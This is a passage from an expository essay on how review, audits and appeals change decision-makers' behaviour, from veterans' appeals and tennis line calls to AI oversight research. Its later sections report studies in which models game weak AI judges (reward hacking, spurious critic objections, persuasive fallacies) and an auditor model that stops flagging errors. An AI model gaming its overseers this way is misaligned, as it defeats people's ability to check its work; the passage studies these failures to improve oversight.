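The lottery shows that review failed to correct the errors that mattered on appeal. It provides much weaker evidence about deterrence, because every draft had a chance of review. If that prospect made judges more careful, it would have improved the unreviewed drafts too, and the two groups would still look alike.

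Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. The attorneys were supposed both to correct errors and to measure the Board's "accuracy", the share of drafts without errors. These aims conflicted because every error the attorneys recorded lowered the reported accuracy of their own employer. In the inspection game, by contrast, a reviewer audits because catching an error brings a reward. Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019) quotes David Ames, a co-author who had worked on the programme, as saying it produced "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems".

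The Board of Veterans' Appeals' reported accuracy stayed at 94% even as the number of cases it decided rose 62%, from 52,661 in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a commentary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined the programme. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), GAO's testimony to Congress, reports that the attorneys counted only errors they considered "undebatable". A majority of the attorneys and their chief had to agree before a memo went to the judge, who could ignore it. Nobody tracked whether the judge had corrected the error.

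In fiscal year 2022, the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts under the newer of the Board's two appeal procedures, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. But from 2019 to 2022, the court remanded all or part of more than 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed.

Both figures can be right, because veterans choose which decisions to appeal. Board officials also note that the court rarely reverses a decision outright, and that the two sides often agree on a remand without a judge examining the case. But about three-quarters of the reasons for remand were that the Board hadn't adequately explained its findings. The Board's own error categories covered poor service, faulty procedure and clear mistakes that changed the outcome. Reviewing more drafts will do little to prevent remands for weak explanations if reviewers aren't looking for that problem.

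The Board also learned little from the errors it did find. Mistakes about its own jurisdiction fell from about 20% of errors in 2021 to 4% in 2022, and officials didn't know why. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined.

GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a web page that tracks four GAO recommendations, shows that the Board had carried out two of them by July 2025. The Board now has written procedures for calculating the rate, and since December 2024 it has used its error memos to ask judges to state within ten days whether they will make the correction. Officials say most judges agree to make it. The Board has not yet produced a full plan for finding the causes of common errors, and it rejected a recommendation to study whether its judges decide consistently, saying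 this could threaten their independence.

This failure could easily recur with AI because it arose from the reviewers' instructions, not from anything specific to human judges. A company that samples its own model's decisions and publishes the error rate has a similar reason to define errors narrowly. It could reduce this conflict of interest by having an outside body define and count the errors while its own staff correct them.

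### Raising the chance of an audit

To test deterrence, researchers need some deciders to face a higher chance of review than others. The economist Benjamin Olken arranged this in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit, but a randomly chosen group was told that an audit was certain. Engineers later took samples from the finished roads to estimate what each should have cost, then compared that with the village's reported spending. In results published in 2007, the certainty of an audit reduced the share of spending that was missing by eight percentage points.

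A good deal of money still went missing, perhaps because even a guaranteed audit did not always lead to punishment. The officials in charge also gave more of the jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit, so some of the wrongdoing may have shifted to a form that auditors were less likely to penalise. Since the experiment compared only audit rates of 4% and 100%, it can't show whether there was a deterrence threshold in between.

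Brazil has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery since 2003. In 2018, Avis, Ferraz and Finan reported that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%, mostly because officials came to expect legal and other penalties beyond losing votes. Also in 2018, Zamboni and Litschig studied municipalities whose annual audit risk had risen by about 20 percentage points. The share of public purchases with irregularities fell by about 15 percentage points, but the quality of local health care did not measurably improve. Auditors can trace a rigged purchase through documents, but they may find no specific rule broken at a poorly run clinic.

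These experiments are good evidence that audits can deter officials who know about them and have something to lose. For AI, they apply most directly to the companies that build and run the systems. They provide little evidence about the effect of the 0.03% review rate in the million-decision example, since the audit rates that changed behaviour were hundreds of times higher.

Decision-makers may also respond to unintended differences in the chance of review. *Do Judges React to the Probability of Appellate Review?* (Berlemann and Christmann, 2016) used case records from a German trial court to show that easily observed features of a case predict whether it will be appealed. Judges' effort varied with this predicted chance of appeal, even after accounting for the case's complexity. The chance of appeal was not randomly assigned, so other differences between cases could explain part of the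 pattern. But the study illustrates a risk for AI training, since a model that can predict from the file who is unlikely to appeal may learn to take less care over those claims.

### Learning from a reversal

Review can change judges' later decisions even if they fear no penalty, because they learn from a reversal what a higher court thinks. This effect is hard to measure by comparing judges who were reversed with judges who were not, since the reversed judges may be worse at the job.

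Norway's courts offer a way around the problem because they randomly assign criminal cases to both trial judges and appeal panels. Some panels reverse more often than others, so two judges who pass equally reasonable sentences may get different feedback by luck. Bhuller and Sigstad (2025), in *Feedback and Learning*, used those differences to isolate the effect of a reversal. They found that judges change how often they impose prison in later cases, in the direction of the reversal. For example, a judge becomes less likely to send the next defendants to prison after a panel replaces a prison sentence with something lighter.

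The response was stronger among judges with weaker prior views and when the reversal carried more information. A judge learning by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, would show both patterns. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that prison is right for a certain kind of case, and that the appeal panel reverses 60% of wrong sentences and 20% of right ones. After a reversal, the judge should be about 57% sure. If the panel instead reversed 60% of wrong sentences and 50% of right ones, the judge should still be about 77% sure.

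Bhuller and Sigstad found that real judges react more strongly to reversals than Bayes' rule warrants, as a judge in the example would by dropping to 40% after one reversal. Overreaction makes wrongful reversals more harmful, because a panel's mistake affects the judge's later cases as well as the one it reviewed. It may also make sentences less predictable, because judges adjust too much to the most recent panel's decision.

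The study doesn't show that the later sentences were better, since there is no independent measure of the right sentence. With an AI system, the developers decide how much to change it after each correction. They could give less weight to reversals from reviewers known to make mistakes, and wait for several reversals of the same kind before changing the system.

### Tennis umpires under Hawk-Eye

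In professional tennis, unlike most settings, researchers can tell how many errors went unappealed. Tournaments began to let players challenge line calls in 2006. Hawk-Eye, a system of linked cameras with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, settled each challenge, and a large screen in the stadium showed the result. The cameras recorded every ball, whether or not a player challenged the call, and at some tournaments they had done so before challenges were allowed.

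Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's matches without challenges and 589 with them. They reconstructed the umpires' original calls from the camera records, the challenge records and match videos. For balls that landed within 100 millimetres of a line, the results were:

| Per 100 calls | Without challenges | With challenges |
|---|---|---|
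| Balls out, but called "in" | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Balls in, but called "out" | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Errors corrected after a challenge | – | 3.5 |
| Errors left standing | 13.9 | 9.0 |

Players got only about 28% of the umpires' mistakes corrected. The other 72% were silent errors, even though the reviewer was almost infallible, answered within moments and was free to use. Each player had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if it failed. Players very rarely ran out, so most silent errors must have other causes. A player may not have seen the mistake, may have benefited from it, or may have been saving a challenge for a more important point.

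Challenges reduced errors by 4.9 per 100 close calls. Corrections account for 3.5 of these and better first calls for the other 1.4, but the second figure is uncertain. After Almog and colleagues allowed for differences between the matches, the fall in first-call errors was 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 0.8, which is compatible with no change. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) reported, from an earlier version of the study, that mistakes fell by 8% overall. The estimate is about the same size in the new version, but it is too imprecise to establish that umpires became more accurate. It does give some reassurance that they didn't become careless by relying on the machine to catch their mistakes.

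The clearer finding is that umpires' mistakes shifted toward wrong "in" calls. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed equally close on the inside, wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. On the closest serves, which are fast and hard to see, the increase outweighed the decrease, and the total error rate rose by 7.3 points, from about 32%.

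Almog and colleagues trace this shift to what happens after a reversal. When Hawk-Eye corrects a wrong "in" call made during a rally, the correction settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops play, so after the correction the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument. An umpire who wants to avoid that argument will call doubtful balls "in".

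The correction rates support this explanation. Challenges overturned 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls, though these are averages over all balls within 100 millimetres and could differ for the very closest ones. An umpire who only wanted to avoid reversals should therefore have called more doubtful balls "out", but umpires called more of them "in". After a reversal, umpires also tended to avoid repeating the same kind of mistake later in the match, especially when they had wrongly called a ball "out".

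Even a very accurate reviewer can change which errors people make if some corrections are more unpleasant than others. This differs from pandering in the model of summary reversal, where deciders fear that a reviewer will reverse a correct ruling without reading it. Hawk-Eye almost never reverses a correct ruling.

The study did not randomly choose which matches allowed challenges, and nearly all the matches without challenges came before those with them. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments that appeared in both periods, their main measure of the shift fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. The records also don't identify individual umpires, so some of the change could be due to different people making the calls. However, an official who helped introduce the system said nobody had told umpires to call more balls "in".

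A change in the mix of errors can alter whether review is worth paying for. Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 per court for a week, or about $80 for each close call. If all errors are equally costly and corrections cause no further trouble, the system was worth its price if each error cost at least $1,645. That threshold would have been $2,174 if umpires had kept making the same mistakes as before. But if a wrong "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, the shift in errors would make review less valuable than the $2,174 figure implies.

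Developers who test an AI reviewer on a stored set of a model's old decisions are making the first kind of calculation. If they then train the model against that reviewer, the model's mix of errors may change, and the old test would no longer describe it. The model has no arguments to avoid, but training that penalised one kind of error more than another would give it a similar incentive. For instance, if an insurer's reviewers find it awkward to recover money already paid, its system might end up denying more doubtful claims.

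### Rationed challenges in baseball

Major League Baseball introduced challenges to ball and strike calls in 2026. Each team starts a game with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. Almog and colleagues cite two early studies of the system. Michopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that umpires can shift their judgement of close pitches during a game when the pressure from challenges is uneven. Lee and co-authors (2026) found that umpires briefly adjusted their calls on close pitches after a call was overturned and after players decided whether to challenge. Both findings fit the tennis results, and the second suggests that umpires' immediate reactions may fade quickly.

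A ration of challenges works like the refundable deposit in the models of appeal. It discourages weak challenges, because a failed one uses up part of the ration, but it doesn't favour people with more money. However, a team with no challenges left can't contest even an obvious mistake, while its opponent may still be able to. This resembles the one-sided appeals that pushed awards away from the right sum in Shavell's model.

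Rationing also relies on people having many decisions to contest. A hospital that disputes an insurer's decisions every week has a reason to save its challenges for the worst errors, but a patient who will dispute only one denial in her life would use her challenge even if her case were weak. An organisation could therefore ration appeals from hospitals and law firms, but would need another way to screen appeals from individuals.

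### Larger panels and more reversals

In tennis, a reversal almost always means the first decision was wrong. In most courts of law, nobody can tell as reliably whether a reversal was right, so a higher reversal rate could mean worse trial judges, more vigilant reviewers or more wrongful reversals.

Larger panels of judges were more likely to reverse decisions in *Trial and Error*, Halberstam's study of more than 20,000 US state supreme court decisions from 1995 to 1998. These courts have five, seven or nine judges. Five-judge courts reversed 28% of the decisions they reviewed. Seven-judge courts were 3–4 percentage points more likely to reverse than five-judge courts, and nine-judge courts were 9–10 points more likely than seven-judge courts. Only five states had nine-judge courts, so the last figure could reflect other features of those states. But the pattern also held within courts. In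 about 5,000 cases, judges were absent for reasons such as a death or departure, and each additional judge on the panel raised the chance of reversal by 2 points.

Halberstam argues that larger panels decide worse. Let q be the share of reviewed decisions that were right and p the chance that the panel rules correctly. The reversal rate is then

q × (1 − p) + (1 − q) × p,

where the first term counts wrongful reversals and the second counts corrected errors. If panels are right more than half the time and reverse less than half the time, q must be above one half. It then follows that a panel which reverses more often, with the same mix of cases, must be right less often. For example, if 80% of the reviewed decisions were right, a reversal rate of 28% would imply that the panel rules correctly 87% of the time, and a rate of 31.5% would imply 81%.

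This contradicts the usual calculation, in which adding independent judges makes a panel more accurate. One possible reason is that members of a large group leave the work to one another. Much of the research on boards and teams that Halberstam reviews suggests that they do.

One of the two assumptions behind this conclusion is that larger courts review the same mix of cases as smaller ones, although most state supreme courts choose what to hear. Halberstam looked for evidence that larger courts were better at picking out wrong decisions and found little. The within-court results also make a difference in case mix a less likely explanation.

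By using a single p, the formula also assumes that a panel is equally good at recognising right and wrong decisions, which is more doubtful. Suppose that 20% of reviewed decisions are wrong, and that a five-judge court corrects 60% of those and wrongly reverses 20% of the others. Its reversal rate is 28%. A seven-judge court that corrected 80% of the errors and wrongly reversed about 19% of the right decisions would have a reversal rate of 31.5%, even though it did better on both counts. We can't distinguish this case from Halberstam's by the reversal rates alone.

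Reviewers' leanings also affect reversal rates. Cohen and Dehejia, in *Judges Judging Judges*, studied federal appeals, where the baseline reversal rate was 39%. After 2000, moving from an all-Republican to an all-Democratic panel raised the reversal rate by about nine percentage points for trial judges nominated by Republicans, and by about a third less for those nominated by Democrats. The differences were greatest in ideological cases.

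So an organisation that adds AI reviewers to a panel and sees more reversals can't conclude that the panel is catching more errors. Unlike a court, it can check this by testing panels of different sizes on the same cases with known answers.

### Why some reviews changed behaviour

The Veterans' Board stands out because review there had no visible effect on the outcomes that researchers measured. Its programme differed from the others in several ways:

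| Setting | What followed when a reviewer found an error | When the decider learned of it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' Board | A memo that the judge could ignore | Before the Board issued the decision | No appreciable change in appeals or remands of reviewed drafts |
| Norwegian courts | A new sentence | After the appeal | Later sentences moved towards the panel's view |
| Tennis | A public reversal | Within moments | Fewer wrong "out" calls, more wrong "in" calls |
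| Indonesian roads | Possible penalties | After the audit | Less money went missing |
| Brazilian municipalities | Possible legal action | After the audit | Less corruption |

The speed of feedback can't explain the difference, because the Board's judges got theirs while their decisions were still drafts, far sooner than a judge whose ruling goes to appeal. Fast feedback probably helps people adjust, as umpires did within a single match, but it wasn't enough at the Board.

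Personal consequences explain more, but a formal penalty doesn't seem to be necessary. Tennis organisers did not use Hawk-Eye's data to evaluate umpires for the first couple of years, but umpires still changed their calls, perhaps because the crowd saw their mistakes. The Norwegian judges' response looks more like learning than fear, since those with the weakest prior views responded most.

In some courts, judges may have career reasons to avoid reversal. *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion* (2026) found that US judges with lower reversal rates are more likely to be promoted. A judge's reversal rate depends partly on the luck of drawing harsh or lenient panels, and the study used that luck to separate the effect of poor judging from that of chance. Its estimates suggest that presidents penalize judges for real errors but not for reversals due to a harsh panel. The method was too weak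 to be conclusive, but if the result is right, the penalty for reversal tracks poor judging more closely than the raw reversal rate would suggest.

The reviewers' own position is probably the main reason for the Board's result. Its attorneys could recommend a correction but not impose one, and they worked for an organisation that wanted a high accuracy score. By contrast, a Norwegian appeal panel can change the sentence, Hawk-Eye's reading settles the line call, and Brazil's federal auditors were examining somebody else's spending.

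One clear failure isn't enough to show whether the attorneys' lack of authority, the accuracy target or the narrow definition of an error contributed most. The Board's recent reform offers a partial test because it tracks judges' responses to error memos without obviously widening what counts as an error. If the Board continues to choose drafts at random, as it was doing when GAO examined it, researchers could repeat Ho and colleagues' comparison on decisions made since December 2024. If judges now correct most of the errors in the memos but the court remands reviewed decisions as often as before, the most likely explanation is that the attorneys are looking for the wrong errors.

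## Experiments on reviewing and correcting AI systems

Researchers can retrain an AI model from scratch under a different risk of reversal, which nobody can do with a judge, and test the result on problems with known answers. Agarwal and colleagues did this for the inspection game, in which audits deter errors and fewer errors then reduce the incentive to audit. They trained two copies of a small language model side by side, one as a *solver* that writes programs and the other as an *auditor* that looks for bugs in them.

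### Training a solver and an auditor together

In their theoretical model, a bad answer brings the solver a bonus of g, because ordinary training tends to reward answers that merely sound right. If the auditor catches the bad answer, the solver earns D less than it would have for a good one. The auditor earns b for a catch, loses f for a false alarm and pays m for every audit. If a is the probability of an audit and q is the share of good answers, the solver does better with good answers when

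a × D > g,

and the auditor does better to audit when

(1 − q) × b > q × f + m.

Neither side has a reason to change only when

a = g/D and q = (b − m)/(b + f).

Without the penalty for false alarms, this game is the same as the one in the claims-officer example, where 95% of decisions were right. If the auditor also loses 10 points for each false alarm, auditing is worthwhile only when bad answers are more common, and the share of good answers falls to 38/50, or 76%. An organisation that punishes reviewers for wrongful reversals may therefore end up with many more errors.

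Two models that learn gradually may also circle around this equilibrium without settling there. In any case, the overseers would prefer a different outcome, in which the solver is nearly always right and the auditor rarely has to act. Agarwal and colleagues try to hold the models near that outcome with a controller that keeps changing the rewards:

1. The controller picks one of eight reward tables.
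2. The solver trains for 75 steps while the auditor stays fixed, and then the auditor trains for 75 steps.
3. The pair attempts a set of held-out problems. It scores 1 for a correct program that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches, 0.1 when the solver declines to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an error that the auditor misses.
4. The controller uses the score to update its estimate of that reward table, then picks again. It favours tables that have done well but keeps trying the ones it is unsure about.

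The researchers ran this cycle 80 times with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, as both solver and auditor. For each problem, the solver writes a Python program or declines. The auditor then either writes one test that a correct program would pass and the solver's program would fail, or declines. Running the program against the problem's own tests shows whether the solver or the auditor was right.

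The main measure was the share of all attempts in which the solver submitted a wrong program, which the paper calls a hallucination. The researchers measured it on held-out problems like those in training and, for some methods, on 400 newer contest problems from a collection called LiveCodeBench:

| Training method | Wrong programs, held-out problems | Wrong programs, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
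| At the start | 61.9% | 85.3% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% | – |
| Solver and auditor, fixed reward for correctness | 60.8% | 84.0% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% | – |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% | 56.8% |

On held-out problems, the changing rewards led to 52% fewer wrong programs than the best alternative, the fixed default rewards. On LiveCodeBench, they led to 32% fewer wrong programs than the fixed reward for correctness.

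Midway through training under the default rewards, the auditor declined to object 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the paradox of the inspection game, since auditing earned less reward as the solver improved. But about 60% of the solver's held-out programs were still wrong at the end of training, so a shortage of errors is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The default rewards deducted 1 point for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, but nothing for declining to test a wrong program, so an auditor that often wrote poor tests would score best by declining to test.

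For tasks without automatic tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose a remedy that they have not yet tried. A judge, who might be a person, would examine every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The random draw would happen after the auditor had decided, and both the solver and the auditor could lose points for any error it exposed. An auditor could then no longer avoid penalties by never flagging anything.

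### Admitting a likely error

Nearly all of the improvement in the solver trained with changing rewards came from declining to answer, and its programming ability barely improved. When the researchers forced it to attempt every problem, it failed 58% of the held-out problems and 85% of the LiveCodeBench ones, similar to the rates for models trained in other ways.

The solver was good at choosing when to decline. When it was forced to answer the problems it had originally declined, 86% of its answers were wrong on the held-out set and 99% on LiveCodeBench. Declining flagged likely errors in advance and lost few correct answers. But the solver also submitted many wrong programs instead of declining. Dividing the number of wrong programs it submitted by the number it produced when forced to answer gives a miss rate of about 49% on held-out problems and 67% on LiveCodeBench. Overseers who reviewed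 only the declined cases would therefore see about half of the errors on held-out problems and a third on LiveCodeBench.

The default reward table shows why such admissions depend on review. The solver earns 1 point for a correct program and 0.1 for declining. A wrong program earns 0.1 if the auditor misses it and −1 if the auditor catches it. If the auditor catches half of all wrong programs, the solver should attempt a problem only if its chance of success is above 38%. If the auditor catches none, the solver never scores better by declining, however unsure it is. For the same reason, a claims officer has to expect some random review before voluntarily reporting a mistake.

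Rewarding admissions without review also failed. When the researchers trained a solver alone and rewarded it for declining, it declined almost everything. The pair's scoring is also questionable, because it gives 0.5 for a caught error and only 0.1 for an admission. On LiveCodeBench, the solver with the fewest wrong programs got a lower overall score than the original model because it declined so often. An organisation that wants honest reports should score them above errors that others have to find.

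The researchers also gave the solver the auditor's objection so that it could revise its program. With changing rewards, the solver repaired 10 programs and broke 13 correct ones, while with the fixed reward for correctness it repaired 15 and broke 4. A model that accepts every objection can therefore undo the benefit of review.

All these results come from one training run per method. A larger model might respond differently, and few tasks come with tests that show which side was right. The method still achieved a positive score when the auditor had less than half as many parameters as the solver, which is encouraging for oversight by weaker systems.

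### Choosing what to escalate

An AI system can attach a confidence score to each answer and pass low-confidence cases to a better reviewer. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) adds a statistical guarantee to this arrangement. Its AI judges predict which of two texts people would prefer. A cheaper model judges first and passes the case to a stronger one if its confidence is below a threshold. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict and a person could take over.

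The researchers set the thresholds using cases people have already judged. They start with a very strict threshold and lower it in small steps, checking how often the AI verdicts above it disagree with the human ones. To allow for luck, they use an upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate instead of the observed rate. Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement, with 90% confidence. If the AI disagrees with people on 12 of 200 accepted cases, the upper limit is about 9% and the threshold can be lowered further. If it disagrees on 16, the observed rate is only 8%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the threshold has to stay higher.

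In a test on summaries of online posts, this method reached 90% agreement with people in 91% of 1,000 trials, as designed. GPT-4 never reached 90% agreement when it judged every case. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its own confidence was at least 90% reached that level of agreement in only 42% of trials.

With this guarantee in place, the AI judges settled only 56% of the cases. In a system that makes a million decisions a day, that would leave 440,000 cases unsettled, far more than 300 reviews could cover. The models are now old, and better ones might settle more. But the guarantee concerns agreement with people, who may be wrong, and it holds only while new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

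How well a confidence score separates good verdicts from bad ones depends on how it is measured. When Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its confidence, the figure it gave was little better than chance. They got better results by running the model five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and using the average support for its verdict as the confidence score.

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAAF*, a review of research on accountability for language models, that measures based on agreement miss errors a model makes consistently. These measures give a warning when a model gives three different answers in ten attempts, but not when it gives the same wrong answer all ten times. Comparing the answer with a trusted source, such as a clinical guideline, can catch some of these errors, but only if the source covers the question.

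Yorke's study of parliamentary questions allows a rough estimate of how many errors such a trigger would miss. The study's eight setups disagreed about 291 of 1,199 questions. Sending all 291 to a reviewer would have covered only about 48% of the cases where the main setup's label differed from the human coders', because on 191 other questions all eight setups agreed on a label that differed from the human one. Some of those human labels are debatable. For example, an MP's question about a women's refuge in financial crisis could reasonably count as either crime or social welfare.

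Changing the configuration can also disable a trigger. In the main setup, Yorke's confidence threshold flagged 36% of outputs, which by calculation contained about 65% of the departures from the human labels. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the threshold caught only about 2% of the departures, probably because the software read the score too early. Accuracy barely changed, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

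A trigger can also combine several warning signs. The health-insurance system in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* drafts a ruling, challenges the draft and then decides how much human review the case needs. In one case, the draft failed two rounds of challenges, so the system held it for human review. The paper reports that the system got 10 of eleven cases right, while two ordinary AI agents got 6 and 5. However, the paper's case-by-case table marks only 9, 5 and 4 as right.

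The system held six of the eleven cases for human review, including both of its errors, so neither error took effect unseen. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because holding six cases at random would have included both errors 27% of the time. The author also chose the cases to expose faults that the system was built to avoid, gave the other agents no way to request review, and did not report what human reviewers decided. The most useful finding may be that one agent correctly worked out in its written analysis that a claim did not meet the criteria, then approved it anyway. A reviewer could catch that type of error quickly by comparing the reasons with the ruling.

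### Opposing AI advocates

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and others proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. It resembles an appeal with a lawyer on each side. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent could expose them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version in which a strong model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. It compared this version with a *consultancy*, in which the judge is given only the proposer's defence.

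The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, raising a balanced measure of the judge's accuracy by 7 to 16 percentage points. The share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points in those pairings, and they rejected right answers about as often as they did without the critic. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and when it took part, the judge did less checking of its own and treated the objection itself as evidence.

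Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest testing two things before using an AI advocate: whether it recognises errors the reviewer misses, and whether the reviewer checks what it says. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so one written objection may be enough.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also found that human judges did better with debate. Participants chose between two claims about an unfamiliar subject, such as mirror life, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but showed no real change in a consultancy with one AI advocate (51.3%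 to 48.8%).

The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the final accuracy was a modest 57.6%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too small to distinguish that accuracy from the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy.

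AI judges had mixed results. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop may be due to chance. Most of the AI judges started with far more right answers than the people did, so they had less to gain from a debate and more to lose. In an earlier experiment on disputed claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges given humanlike personas did better than people, with 78.5% accuracy compared with 70.1%.

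Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. When the three judges were copies of one model, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. When the judges were different models, these rates were 19% and 26%. Copies already share blind spots, and discussion can apparently make this worse. An organisation that uses a panel should probably record each vote before the reviewers see one another's views.

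### Debate as a training method

Debate may be more valuable during training, when a model has thousands of chances to find its judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics using a weaker AI judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used to measure the results.

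In ordinary training, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% in ordinary training, and 77.3% when rewards were based on the correct answers.

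The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability is important because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. They need a method that doesn't lose accuracy if they train for too long. The result is also encouraging for scalable oversight, since the judge could solve only 67% of the problems itself, but training with this judge produced a model that solved 75%.

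The method needed to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues believe that fooling the judge is probably the default outcome. They cite a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and others in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A human appeals office faces the same danger if it sets no length limit on AI-written appeals.

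### How well people catch AI errors

The consultancy result also measures how well people detect errors when an AI explains itself. Participants could question the AI, which argued for a true claim in some sessions and a false one in others. If it argued for each about equally often, a final accuracy of 48.8% means that people accepted false claims about as often as true ones. Even with the explanation and the chance to ask questions, they showed no measurable ability to tell true claims from false ones. One-sided explanations had a similar effect on Elasky and colleagues' AI judges, which became more likely to agree with the proposer whether the proposer was right or wrong.

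The way an argument is written can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side to use logical fallacies, needless jargon, extra length or repeated appeals to early information. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. If the wrong side used such a style, a reader's chance of choosing correctly would fall from 60% to about 51%.

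Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average AI argument may be less manipulative than those in the study. But a model trained to win verdicts would face similar selection, since training reinforces whatever sways the judge. The study also can't show which of the four styles did the most damage.

These experiments gave people cases in which half the available answers were wrong, but errors are much rarer in ordinary review. Suppose reviewers examine 300 random decisions, three of them wrong, and judge right and wrong decisions alike with 57.6% accuracy. They would catch one or two of the errors and reverse about 126 correct decisions. Confidence is some guide to accuracy. Among Carro and colleagues' participants who had read a debate, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time. Even so, reviewers with this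 level of accuracy should reverse a decision only when they can point to a specific, checkable mistake.

Rare errors may also make reviewers less attentive. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A reviewer who sees three errors in 300 files is in a similar position, and a heavy workload could plausibly make them miss more.

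An organisation can measure how often reviewers miss errors by planting known errors among the files, as some airports do with images of weapons. With 30 planted errors a day, about 10% of the files reviewers see would be wrong, instead of 1%, which might help keep them alert. After 20 days, the organisation would have 600 tests. If reviewers missed 20% of the planted errors, the standard error of that estimate would be about 1.6 percentage points. The organisation could then compare short shifts with long ones, or files that include the AI system's explanation with files that don't. The planted errors would need to resemble real ones, and the organisation would have to remove the planted cases before any decision took effect.

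### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

If people can't judge a very capable model directly, they might oversee a slightly stronger AI system, which oversees a stronger one, and so on. Researchers call this *nested oversight*. Unlike an appeal court, each reviewer is less capable than the system it reviews.

In 2025, Engels and co-authors measured how oversight changes with capability in four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a wargame. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate for nested oversight at a given gap in ability. In all four games, oversight became less likely to succeed as the overseen system grew stronger.

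The gaps are in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. In an even contest, a player rated d points below an opponent wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^(d/400)).

That is about 9% for a gap of 400 points and 24% for a gap of 200. If oversight worked like an even contest and every step had to succeed, nesting it by splitting a 400-point gap into two steps of 200 would lower the chance of success from 9% to about 6% (0.24²).

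Nesting helps only if the task favours the overseer enough to make small steps very safe. For example, if oversight succeeded 60% of the time across a gap of 400 points but 95% across a gap of 100, four 100-point steps would all succeed 81% of the time (0.95⁴). This assumes that failures at different steps are independent, which is unlikely if all the models come from one developer. An 81% success rate would still be poor protection for an irreversible decision. For ordinary errors, overseers could combine nested oversight with samples that they check themselves.

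### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Adding AI reviewers can also lead each one to leave the checking to others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They had to choose between safety and cost, because catching 95% of cases among the test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

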